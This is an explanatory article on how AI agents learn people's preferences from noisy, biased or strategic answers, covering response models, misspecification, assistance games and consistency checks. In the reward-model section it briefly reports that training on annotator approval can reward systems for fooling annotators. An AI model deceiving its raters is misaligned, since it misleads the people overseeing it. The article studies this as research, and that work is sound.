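# Learning a Person's Preferences from Noisy, Inconsistent or Strategic Answers

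## How an agent learns goals by asking, and how answers go wrong

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what a person wants by asking them. Decision analysts developed it for hard choices such as medical treatment, and it is now a practical problem for AI agents that book travel, buy goods and write messages on someone's behalf. Such an agent has to choose by the person's standards without having a complete written statement of them. It can't use another user's standards instead. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, noted that what people value varies widely between users, even when everything else about the decision stays the same.

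*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) reports that clinicians have often applied one "universal" set of values to everyone without asking patients for their own, which led to a uniform recommendation of prenatal testing for women above 35. The tests raise the risk of miscarriage. In the paper's analysis, the best course depended considerably on how the individual woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

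A single instruction at the start is not enough either, because people state their goals badly and leave things out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. People more often leave things out. The 63 active users of FlatFinder, a student housing website with ten attributes per listing, stated fewer than 2.4 preferences on average when they began a search.

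*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) also reports a supervised study in which 40 students used the site with and without suggestions. A suggestion was a flat that would become the best choice if the student had a preference they had not yet mentioned. Afterwards, each student read the whole list to find their real favourite. Of the 20 who searched first without suggestions, 45% had found it on that search, and 80% had found it after a second search with suggestions. Searching twice could explain some of that gain, but of the 20 students who had suggestions from the start, 72% found their favourite on the first search. These students mentioned a good part of what they wanted only when something prompted them to.

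### Ana's flat

Ana asks an agent to find her a flat. The agent can look up rents and travel times, but it does not know how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth to her, and Ana may never have put a figure on it herself. The search comes down to a flat that costs €900 a month and is 40 minutes from her office, and one that costs €1,050 and is 15 minutes away. The nearer flat costs €150 more a month and takes 25 minutes off the journey, so it is the better flat for Ana if each minute off the journey is worth more than €6 a month to her.

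Ana's *utility function* is a numerical description of how much she values each possible outcome. Here it depends on only one unknown number, how much a minute is worth to her. A *query* is a question the agent asks her to learn that function, such as "Would you pay €150 more a month to cut your commute from 40 minutes to 15?" The agent also needs a *response model*, an assumption about how likely each answer is given what she wants. Suppose it assumes an *error rate* of 10%, meaning that one time in ten Ana gives the answer that does not match her preference.

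Suppose too that the agent began by thinking €4 and €8 a minute equally likely, and that Ana says yes. Its *posterior*, meaning its probabilities over her possible utility functions after the answer, is then 90% on €8 and 10% on €4, so it should take the near flat. *Regret* is the value Ana loses if the other flat would have been better for her. If a minute is really worth €4, she pays €150 for a saving worth €100, so her regret is €50 a month. There is a 10% chance of this, so the expected regret is €5 a month. Before the question, the expected regret was €25 a month for either flat.

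This calculation assumes that Ana gets 10% of such questions wrong. If she actually gets 40% wrong, a yes should leave the agent only 60% confident in €8, with an expected regret of €20, but the agent will act as if the expected regret were €5. This kind of mismatch between the response model and how the person really answers is called *misspecification*.

### Two traditions of asking

Most of these terms come from decision analysis, which assumes that the respondent already has a utility function and can report it. Its classic query is the standard gamble, in which the person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. A medical interviewer might ask about a pill that cures a condition with probability *p* and otherwise causes a painless death, varying *p* until the answer changes. Chajewska and colleagues acknowledged that people find this hard,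 that a significant share give inconsistent answers even after training, and that different methods produce very different results for the same person. Their prenatal problem also had more than 70 outcomes, too many to go through before the person tired. Their program therefore kept a probability distribution over the utility function instead of trying to determine it exactly. It asked the question expected to improve the decision most, and stopped once expected regret fell below a threshold. Boutilier added fixed probabilities of a wrong answer and a penalty for each question, to account for the mental burden on the user, among other things. He treated the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (the POMDP of his title), a standard model of acting step by step while part of the situation stays hidden. Here the hidden part is the utility function, which doesn't change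 during the interview.

*Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) describes four steps in answering a survey question: interpreting it, searching memory for relevant information, combining that information into a judgment, and translating the judgment into one of the answers offered. If Ana is asked how much a short commute matters, she has to decide whether the question means door to door, recall journeys she has made, weigh them up and pick a point on a scale. A respondent who does all this thoroughly is *optimizing*. One who settles for the first acceptable answer is *satisficing*, and in the extreme case skips memory and judgment and picks whatever looks reasonable. Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the respondent's ability or motivation falls. *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* argues that the purely cognitive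 account neglected motives and social pressures. On these accounts, a respondent may have no finished preference to report, and may not care much whether the answer is accurate.

Researchers in both traditions agree that answers are least reliable when a person is close to the boundary between two answers. Chajewska and colleagues expected most errors to occur around the point of indifference. Krosnick and Presser cite research on rating scales in which people whose true judgment lay near the boundary between two answers were more likely to switch from one occasion to the next. If a minute is worth €6.10 to Ana, the €150 question is close to the worst one for getting a dependable answer, though a mistake there would also leave her only slightly worse off.

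### Four faults with different causes

Some wrong answers are random slips. Ana misreads 15 minutes as 50 or taps the wrong button, but she would not make the same mistake tomorrow. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) models a person choosing a house to rent by assuming that each answer has the same small chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The paper also points out that a program that makes no allowance for slips discards every utility function that contradicts an answer, so one mistake can permanently rule out the true one.

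Low effort and fatigue cause a different kind of error. By the thirtieth pair of flats, Ana wants to be finished and picks the one on the left each time.

The wording and context of a question can also change the answer. Ana agrees to pay "€150 a month" to live 25 minutes closer to work but refuses to pay "€1,800 a year" for the same thing. Asking about the wrong topic can also mislead the search. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of a student who wants an unfurnished place and has no view on its type. Asked whether she prefers a room, a studio or an apartment, she may say "apartment" because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished, and the search then moves away from the studio that would have suited her best. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, by Perrault and Boutilier, starts from the premise that in many settings people answer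 more easily and accurately about conditions they are in, or were in recently, than about remote ones. If Ana has always lived ten minutes from work, her opinion of a 40-minute commute is partly a guess.

Finally, people may misreport out of self-interest. Ana could pay €1,050, but she tells the agent that her limit is €950 because she expects it to spend up to whatever limit she gives. People may also misreport to look good rather than to save money. Krosnick and Presser class such answers as motivated misreporting, distinct from honest failures of memory.

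The cause of wrong answers matters because asking more questions and averaging the answers corrects only independent errors. With an error rate of 10%, the majority of three independent answers is wrong about 3% of the time, and the majority of five less than 1%. Escamocher and colleagues prove a more general version for the questions on which a false utility function disagrees with the true one. On average, the false function contradicts more of the person's answers than the true one does. This difference grows in proportion to the number of such questions, while its random spread grows only with the square root of that number. At a 10% error rate, 25 such questions give an expected difference of 20 contradictions, with a standard deviation of 3.

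None of this applies to errors with a common cause. If the yearly wording lowers Ana's apparent value for a minute from €8 to €5, asking a hundred questions in that wording will narrow the agent's posterior around €5, the wrong figure. Survey statisticians have long known about this problem. *Understanding the question* (2004), a review essay in the journal *Survey Methodology*, treats the exchange of question and answer as a source of non-random measurement error. Extra questions also make fatigue worse. Ana will repeat her false limit of €950 however often the agent asks, so an agent that judged answers only by their consistency would rank this one among her most reliable.

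An agent can seldom tell from a single answer why the person gave it. If a minute is worth €8 to Ana and she says no to the €150 question, she may have made a mistake, stopped reading, reacted to the phrasing or decided to bargain. To tell these apart, the agent needs to vary its questions or know something about what she thinks it will do with her reply.

### Comparisons and reward models

Developers of language models use many human answers at once, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method is appealing because a good objective is hard to write by hand. People compare two outputs of a system, or two stretches of its behaviour, and pick the better one. A learning program fits a *reward model* to these picks, adjusting it until the chosen outputs tend to score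 higher than the rejected ones. Further training then shifts the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

With enough comparisons, annotators' independent errors mostly cancel out, but the reward model learns the mistakes they share, and training reinforces them. For example, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that annotators can approve of unhelpful actions that fool them, which gives the system an incentive to deceive. They add that training for highly rated single replies discourages a system from asking clarifying questions. A system trained this way would tend to recommend a flat to Ana when it should first ask about her commute.

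### The assistance game

An *assistance game* treats the person as a player with choices of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so.) The game has two players, a human and a robot, and a single reward function that pays both of them the same amount. The reward at each step depends on the state of the world, on both players' actions, and on a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants; for Ana, θ is the worth of a minute. Chance draws θ at the start from a prior distribution that both players know. Only the human sees the result. From then on both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and the best pair of strategies is the one that maximises

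$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big],$$

the expected sum of shared rewards, where *s* is the state, the two *a* terms are the human's and the robot's actions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The robot's payoff depends on a number it cannot see, so it gains by learning that number, and the human gains by teaching it because the human's payoff depends on what the robot does. Teaching can look different from ordinary behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it, and that a good teacher would stop to explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is. Someone who chooses actions or answers for their effect on the learner is therefore not necessarily working against it. Ana's false limit, however, makes sense only if she doubts that the agent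 shares her goal. If the agent maximised her reward and she trusted it to, it would not spend up to her limit without good reason, and she could safely tell it the truth.

That reassurance weakens once the agent serves several people. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility theorems from voting theory then apply, and that people with differing interests may mislead the robot about their payoffs. If Ana shares the flat with someone who works across town, each of them can gain by exaggerating how much they hate commuting.

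Even with one person and a shared goal, the agent still needs a response model, and a poor one can undo the benefit of this arrangement. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example in which a person and a robot together build one of two block shapes. The robot interprets each of the person's moves as if the person were building alone. For one of the shapes, a person who wants it cannot stop the robot from completing the other if the robot starts out more than two-thirds convinced that the other is wanted. If the robot instead interprets the moves as deliberate signals, the person can correct it in a single move.

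Limits on computation long kept assistance games to about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained an assistant for building houses in the game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. With a simulated builder, the assistant cut the builder's own actions from 200 to 158, while the finished share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help. To train the assistant, the researchers first had to model how people act when pursuing a goal, and they list the accuracy of that model as one of the two main obstacles to using assistance games.

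## Choosing a model of how people answer

Four response models are in common use, and they disagree mainly about how often people get easy questions wrong compared with hard ones.

For a question with options A and B, let $d = U(A) - U(B)$ be the difference in their value to the person. In Ana's case, A is the near flat, which leaves her €50 a month better off if a minute is worth €8 to her and €50 a month worse off if it is worth €4. If we count €50 a month as one unit of utility, $d$ is +1 under the €8 hypothesis and −1 under the €4 hypothesis.

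### Four response models

In the *error-free model* the person always picks the better option, however small the difference:

$$P(A) = 1 \ \text{ if } d > 0, \qquad P(A) = 0 \ \text{ if } d < 0.$$

The *constant-error model* allows for slips at a fixed rate ε:

$$P(A) = 1 - \varepsilon \ \text{ if } d > 0, \qquad P(A) = \varepsilon \ \text{ if } d < 0.$$

The 10% error rate in Ana's earlier example was of this kind. It suits slips of the finger, which are as likely on easy questions as on hard ones, but not close calls, where people waver.

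In the *Boltzmann model* the chance of choosing an option rises exponentially with its utility, at a rate set by the parameter β (beta):

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}, \qquad \text{and with two options} \qquad P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}.$$

The two-option form is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. Developers commonly use it to fit reward models to human comparisons. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the formula approaches the error-free model.

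The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. In *Thurstone's model* the person's impression of each option is its true utility plus random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the person picks whichever option makes the better impression:

$$P(A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

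The table gives the chance of a wrong answer under each model, for four sizes of the difference between the flats. The noise in Thurstone's model is set to match β = 1 as closely as possible.

| Response model | €5 a month | €50 | €150 | €300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant error, ε = 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 48% | 27% | 4.7% | 0.25% |
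| Boltzmann, β = 3 | 43% | 4.7% | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| Thurstone | 48% | 28% | 3.9% | 0.02% |

Thurstone's model and the Boltzmann model are nearly interchangeable on hard questions, but on very easy ones a surprising answer carries about twelve times as much weight under Thurstone's model.

Both have trouble with a plain mis-tap on an easy question, because they make it close to impossible. A common repair is to assume that with some small probability λ the person wasn't attending and picked at random:

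$$P(A) = \frac{\lambda}{2} + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}.$$

With λ at 2%, no single answer can shift the odds between two hypotheses by more than a factor of 99. Without λ, at β = 3, one wrong tap on a question worth €150 either way shifts the odds by a factor of about 8,000.

### What one answer is worth

Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose €4 and €8 are equally likely at the start and Ana says yes. With β = 1 she had a 73% chance of saying yes if a minute is worth €8 and a 27% chance if it is worth €4, so

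$$P(€8 \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73.$$

With β = 3 the two chances are 95% and 5%, and the same answer raises the agent's probability for €8 to 95%. Her yes multiplies the odds on €8 by $e^{\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and 20 when β is 3.

The error-free model would take the agent straight to 100%. It would also let one mistake rule out the truth permanently. If €8 is the truth and Ana taps "no" by mistake, the posterior on €8 drops to zero and stays there, because later answers only multiply it. Her next "yes" rules out €4 as well, leaving the agent with no hypothesis. With a constant error rate of 10%, the mistaken "no" leaves 10% on €8, and two correct answers raise it to 90%.

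An agent that overestimates β makes a milder version of the same mistake. Like an agent that assumes too low an error rate, it underestimates its expected regret, so it may well stop asking too early. It also gives up good prior knowledge too easily. Suppose Ana's true β is 1, and her past choices of flat made €4 five times as likely as €8. If the agent correctly assumes β = 1, one yes raises the probability of €8 to 35% and the agent still prefers the far flat, but if it assumes β = 3, the same yes raises the probability to 80% and the agent switches.

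In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this. When a person picks an inferior option, the probability of that pick under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. When the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function stays among the best-fitting ones whatever β the agent assumes. They therefore advise erring on the side of a low β.

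They also ran simulations in small grid worlds, where a robot inferred what a person valued from five pieces of feedback. One version of the robot assumed β = 1. Another first fitted β to 20 responses about goals the experimenters had assigned, so the right answers were known. When the simulated people were very noisy, fitting β greatly reduced regret, almost to the level of a robot that had the true β.

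A study with seven people gave a similar result for demonstrations, which the experimenters had made difficult with slippery controls. On comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly, fitting made little difference. Seven people is a small sample, and the calibration is awkward to carry over to someone like Ana, who would have to answer as if a minute were worth, say, €7 to her. (Repeating questions is another way to estimate an error rate.)

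Assuming a low β can do harm. In one simulation, people had a β of 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, and the robot could choose which to request. The robot assumed a β of 1 for both, so it underrated the comparisons and learned less because of what it chose to request.

Utility enters the formula only as the product βU, so doubling every utility and halving β changes nothing. If the agent has β wrong by the same factor for every question, and has plenty of answers, it recovers Ana's utilities in the right order but on the wrong scale. Mistakes about β matter most when reliability varies from question to question, because the agent may then get the order wrong too.

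Suppose Ana answers concrete questions with β = 3 and abstract ones with β = 1, and has given one concrete yes and two abstract noes, all on questions worth one unit either way. Weighted by the correct β, her answers favour €8 by 73% to 27%. An agent that assumes β = 1 throughout gets 27% to 73%. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes that reward models vary β from one comparison to the next according to how reliable the feedback is likely to be, so that less reliable comparisons count for less.

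### Biases that the Boltzmann model leaves out

A Boltzmann chooser makes more mistakes on hard questions but, unlike real people, has no systematic biases. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured what happens when an agent ignores these biases. They used simulated people because checking the agent's inference requires knowing the true reward function, which nobody knows for real people.

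They started from the Bellman update, a standard way to compute the best plan. It values each situation at the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, and repeats the calculation until the values settle. They changed one component at a time to create eight kinds of imperfect planner. For example, one looked only a few steps ahead, another overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and another weighed losses more heavily than gains. Each planner then acted in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. A program computed the exact posterior from up to 30 moves, so approximation errors could not affect the comparison.

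When the program wrongly assumed a Boltzmann planner, its inference was often very poor, and could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. This mistake hurt inference far more than the differences between one bias and another. When the program assumed the right type of bias, it often did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption, even with the wrong parameter. The same was true when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a steep discount rate for someone who ignored everything beyond the next few steps.

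A rough model of the right bias can be enough. For example, Ana turns down a flat that would be worth €50 a month more to her over a two-year lease, because moving in costs a one-off €600. An agent that assumes she is weighing the whole lease wrongly concludes that the flat is worth less than €25 a month extra to her. If she is in fact thinking only six months ahead, her refusal shows only that it is worth less than €100. An agent that assumed eight months would be slightly off, but its conclusion of "less than €75" would still be consistent with the true value of €50. Raising or lowering β can't correct the first agent's mistake, because Ana isn't choosing erratically and would turn the flat down every time.

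More surprisingly, Chan and colleagues also found that when the program had the correct model of the person, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality allowed better inference than perfect rationality did, at least at some settings. The exception was the planner that weighed losses more heavily. A perfect planner often does the same thing under many different preferences, so the program can't tell from its behaviour which preferences it has. In one grid world, the rational planner always went around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whatever the smaller one was worth. The short-sighted planner went for the smaller reward if it was worth anything at all, so its choice showed whether that reward had any value.

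Chan and colleagues tested a program that infers which of four possible reward functions a simulated driver has. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the program learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much speed mattered to the driver. With this driver, the probability the program assigned to the true reward function rose from one in four to about one in two.

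Random errors can be informative in the same way. If Ana never erred, she would always say yes to the €150 question, whether a minute was worth €7 or €20 to her. If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she says yes about 62 times out of 100 at €7 and 73 times at €8, so we can estimate how strong her preference is from how often she errs. This works only if her errors are independent, which they may not be, because people can repeat the same mistake.

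### How much a small modelling error matters

Nobody has a perfect model of how people answer, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct results. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. Both theorems measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both also assume that the agent picks the best-fitting parameters θ instead of keeping a posterior over them.

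The discouraging theorem covers people who choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any tolerance, however small, a person could behave in a way that stays within that tolerance of the model and makes each observed action the most likely one, yet leads to a large error in the inferred parameters. The squared error is more than half of the largest possible. Hong and colleagues constructed such a person by changing the probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. To match this construction, a real person would have to behave oddly at exactly the actions the agent happened to observe, and normally at all those right next to them.

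Their encouraging theorem rules out such spikes by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as the reward for something rises, the person never becomes less likely to choose it. Under that assumption, with a constant *c* for how strongly it holds,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[ D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

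Here θ\* is the true parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, π\* is how the person really behaves in situation *s*, and π̃ is how the agent assumes they behave. Halving the error in the model halves this upper limit on the squared error in the inferred reward.

For Ana, the assumption would mean, among other things, that she never becomes less willing to pay for a short commute as she values her time more. Hong and colleagues show that the assumption can fail even in a simple navigation problem, and they warn that anyone who relies on the bound where it doesn't hold could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

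Their experiments support the encouraging theorem. In three grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the reward error shrank as the model error shrank. They then recorded ten people playing, most of whom failed to allow properly for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This was a favourable test, because only one number had to be inferred and the ten people's play had been pooled into one policy.

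Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how these theorems measure error, because two reward functions can be close in squared distance and still rank every course of action in opposite order, while two that are far apart can rank them identically. They instead use a distance that is zero exactly when the rankings agree, and their results are much more pessimistic. For any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a nearly opposite ranking. Slightly wrong assumptions about the discount rate or the effects of actions can also produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. However, a wrong β on its own leaves the ranking intact because, as explained above, it changes only the scale of the inferred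 reward.

These are worst cases, and some matter less than they seem to. Someone who barely cares which flat they get answers almost at random, as does someone with the opposite faint preferences, so a tiny modelling error can cause one to be mistaken for the other. This is a complete failure under Skalse and Abate's distance, which ignores the scale of the rewards, though neither person would lose much from the mistake. The results also assume the true reward function could be almost anything, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower set of candidates might avoid some of the problems.

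An agent that only has to learn how much Ana values a minute has a much easier task than one that has to infer all her goals from watching her. If she compares two flats directly, with rents and travel times stated, the agent also doesn't have to assume a discount rate, which it could get wrong. It does have to assume one when the moving fee is included, because Ana pays the fee up front and gets the benefits of moving later.

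### People who are still learning what they like

All these results assume that the person knows what is good for them, even if they pursue it badly. But Ana may have moved to a new city and be trying the bus, the tram and a bicycle to find out which commute she can stand. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied what an observer can infer about the preferences of someone in this position. The observer sees only the person's choices, while the person also feels how good each one was.

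What the observer can learn depends on how the person learns. A *no-regret* learner's average shortfall per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can identify the best option from such a person by assuming that their latest choice is the best one. With this method, if rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall over any number of rounds exceeds the learner's by at most one unit.

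The observer may not learn anything more. A person who takes the tram every day has no regret whether the tram is far better than the other two options or all three are equally good. The choices are the same in both cases, so the observer's error about the full reward function may not shrink, however long it watches. This matters when the tram is out of service and the agent has to pick the next best option.

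An observer can recover the whole reward function of a learner who chooses by the Boltzmann model, using estimates that gradually approach the truth. The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each option, takes logarithms and divides by β. If Ana has taken the tram 60% of the time, the bus 30% and the bicycle 10%, then with β = 1 the tram is worth ln(60/30) ≈ 0.7 units more than the bus, and the bus ln(30/10) ≈ 1.1 units more than the bicycle. If Ana's estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error also tends to zero.

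This requires the observer to know β and Ana to have tried every option at least once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that the Boltzmann model doesn't really describe people of limited ability, because a person would have to know every option's exact reward to follow it. Their results are theorems, without experiments on people, but they show how much of the apparent power of preference learning can come from the assumed form of people's mistakes.

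### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

The agent might try to learn the response model as well as the person's preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists this as one of two ways to reduce misspecification, the other being to add detail to the model by hand. However, learning both makes identifiability harder. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited data from it would determine a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. When the response model is also unknown, unlimited data is not enough to determine such a reward function.

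Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even if an agent knows exactly how the person would behave in every situation, every reward function fits that behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and simply produces the behaviour. Without further assumptions, whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function it can't rule out is at least half of the worst possible regret.

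Armstrong and Mindermann argue that giving simpler explanations higher prior probability doesn't help here, although it usually gets around theorems of this kind. They measure the simplicity of a pair (a person's preferences and how the person acts on them) by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and they show that several absurd pairs are about as short as any pair can be. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do.

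They also show that reversing both parts of the true pair gives another pair of about the same length. In the reversed pair, Ana wants the worst flat and always picks the opposite of what she wants. The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity, because changing the sign of β and of every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Requiring β to be positive assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer.

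In a further, weaker step of the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But any explanation that reproduces all of a person's behaviour has to reproduce these details, so the true pair might still be the shortest. Parallel reasoning would also suggest that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, which few physicists would accept. This objection doesn't apply to the reversed pair, because it adds only a few symbols to the true one.

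Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that no observation of behaviour could establish. Such assumptions can help a great deal. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that an agent can deduce a person's preferences from their behaviour if it knows how the person departs from rationality.

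The essay *Normative assumptions* looks for candidate assumptions in the judgements people already make about each other, such as the near-universal view that being influenced by irrelevant numbers is a bias, not a preference. One candidate is that people's stated regrets are accurate. A sequel with the same title extends this to everything people say about their values, but notes that they sometimes lie. Asking Ana therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Her answer is also behaviour, and to learn from it the agent needs a response model, which is an assumption about how her answers relate to what she wants.

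How many assumptions the agent needs is an open question. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic case and a pessimistic one. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples, such as "people are at least weakly rational" or "this is a bias", are enough for the agent to make sense of psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, from which it learns the rest. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases share so many brain mechanisms that a few labels don't separate them. The agent then forms categories that fit the examples but misclassify other cases. More intelligence doesn't help, because the boundary between preference and bias is itself unclear.

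Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The same preferences underlie both, but some biases differ. For instance, people discount the future more heavily when they act than when they say how one ought to act. If Ana turns down the flat with the €600 fee but approves when a friend takes a similar one, the difference is evidence that she refused out of short-sightedness. Martin expects that the agent would still need some labels, though perhaps fewer. The comparison doesn't help when a bias affects actions and approval equally, for example if a yearly price put Ana off the near flat and also made her think her friend was foolish to rent it.

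## Measuring how consistent a person's answers are

An agent needs to estimate how often Ana's answers are wrong, but it has no record of her true preferences to check them against. The usual substitute is *test-retest consistency*, how often she gives the same answer when the agent repeats a question. If she picks the near flat once and the far flat later, and nothing has changed in between, one of those answers was wrong. The agent can work out an error rate from the share of repeated questions she answers differently, as long as her errors are independent.

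### What each check can find

The simplest check is for the agent to ask Ana to choose between the €900 and €1,050 flats, ask her several other things, and then show her the same two flats with left and right swapped. If Ana always picks the flat on the left just to get finished, she would look perfectly consistent on an exact repeat, but she will contradict herself every time the flats are swapped.

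The time between the two questions matters too. Jenke and King (2026) explain in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* that a person asked again after a few minutes may remember their first answer, and that after a few weeks they may have changed their mind for a good reason.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Slips, guessing, lack of an opinion | Picking by position, and any mistake or lie the person repeats |
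| Repeat with options swapped | The same, and picking by position | Any mistake or lie the person repeats |
| Reworded repeat | Answers that depend on the phrasing | A bias that both wordings share |
| Attention check, such as "select 'strongly disagree' here" | Not reading that question | Carelessness elsewhere, and lack of an opinion |

Someone who misunderstands the question the same way every time passes all four. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of annotators who rate whether an AI's reply is "helpful". One takes the word to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, so both answer consistently but rate different things. Ana could do the same by counting only her time on the train whenever the agent asks about a 15-minute commute. To find out, the agent has to ask her what she took the question to mean. With many respondents, researchers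 can also test whether groups who agree on related questions disagree on this one.

Attention checks are less dependable than their popularity suggests. Jenke and King tried six common ones and found pass rates from about 30% to nearly 100%. When they gave people the same check at the start and end of a survey, the results changed about as often as answers to ordinary questions did. Still, people who failed contradicted themselves more on average. Jenke and King recommend instead asking people how preoccupied they were with other worries just before the survey, because the answer is stable and the other questions don't affect it. Only 6% of people changed their answer between the start and end of a survey, and those who said "very" contradicted themselves 13 percentage points more often than those who said "not at all".

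### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose that Ana gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, independently each time. Her two answers match if both are right, which has probability (1 − *e*)², or if both are wrong, which has probability *e*². The expected agreement *A* is therefore

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

Agreement, *A*, is 100% if a person never errs and 50% if she answers at random. When *A* falls well below 50%, the formula has no solution, and people are probably choosing options by their position.

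In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to conjoint experiments, which closely resemble Ana's choice of flat. People in these experiments choose between two options, such as political candidates or housing developments, whose features the researchers set at random. Clayton and colleagues reran eight published studies with new respondents. Each person made five choices and then, a few moments later, repeated the first one with the two options' positions swapped.

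Across the eight studies, people gave the same answer to a repeated question 73.0% to 80.7% of the time, with an average of 77%, even though the researchers had dropped everyone who failed an attention check. None of the 9,472 people surveyed reported noticing a repeated question. If the agreement rate *A* is rounded to 75%, the error rate, (1 − √(2*A* − 1))/2, is 14.6%, meaning that about one answer in seven did not match the person's own preference.

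Errors of this kind also distort totals. If a share π of people really prefer the near flat, the share who say so is made up of those who prefer it and answer correctly and those who don't and answer wrongly:

$$\text{observed} = \pi(1-e) + (1-\pi)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{\text{observed} - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

An observed share of 60% therefore becomes (0.600 − 0.146) / 0.707, or about 64%. The correction reverses the effect of random errors, which move every share towards 50%.

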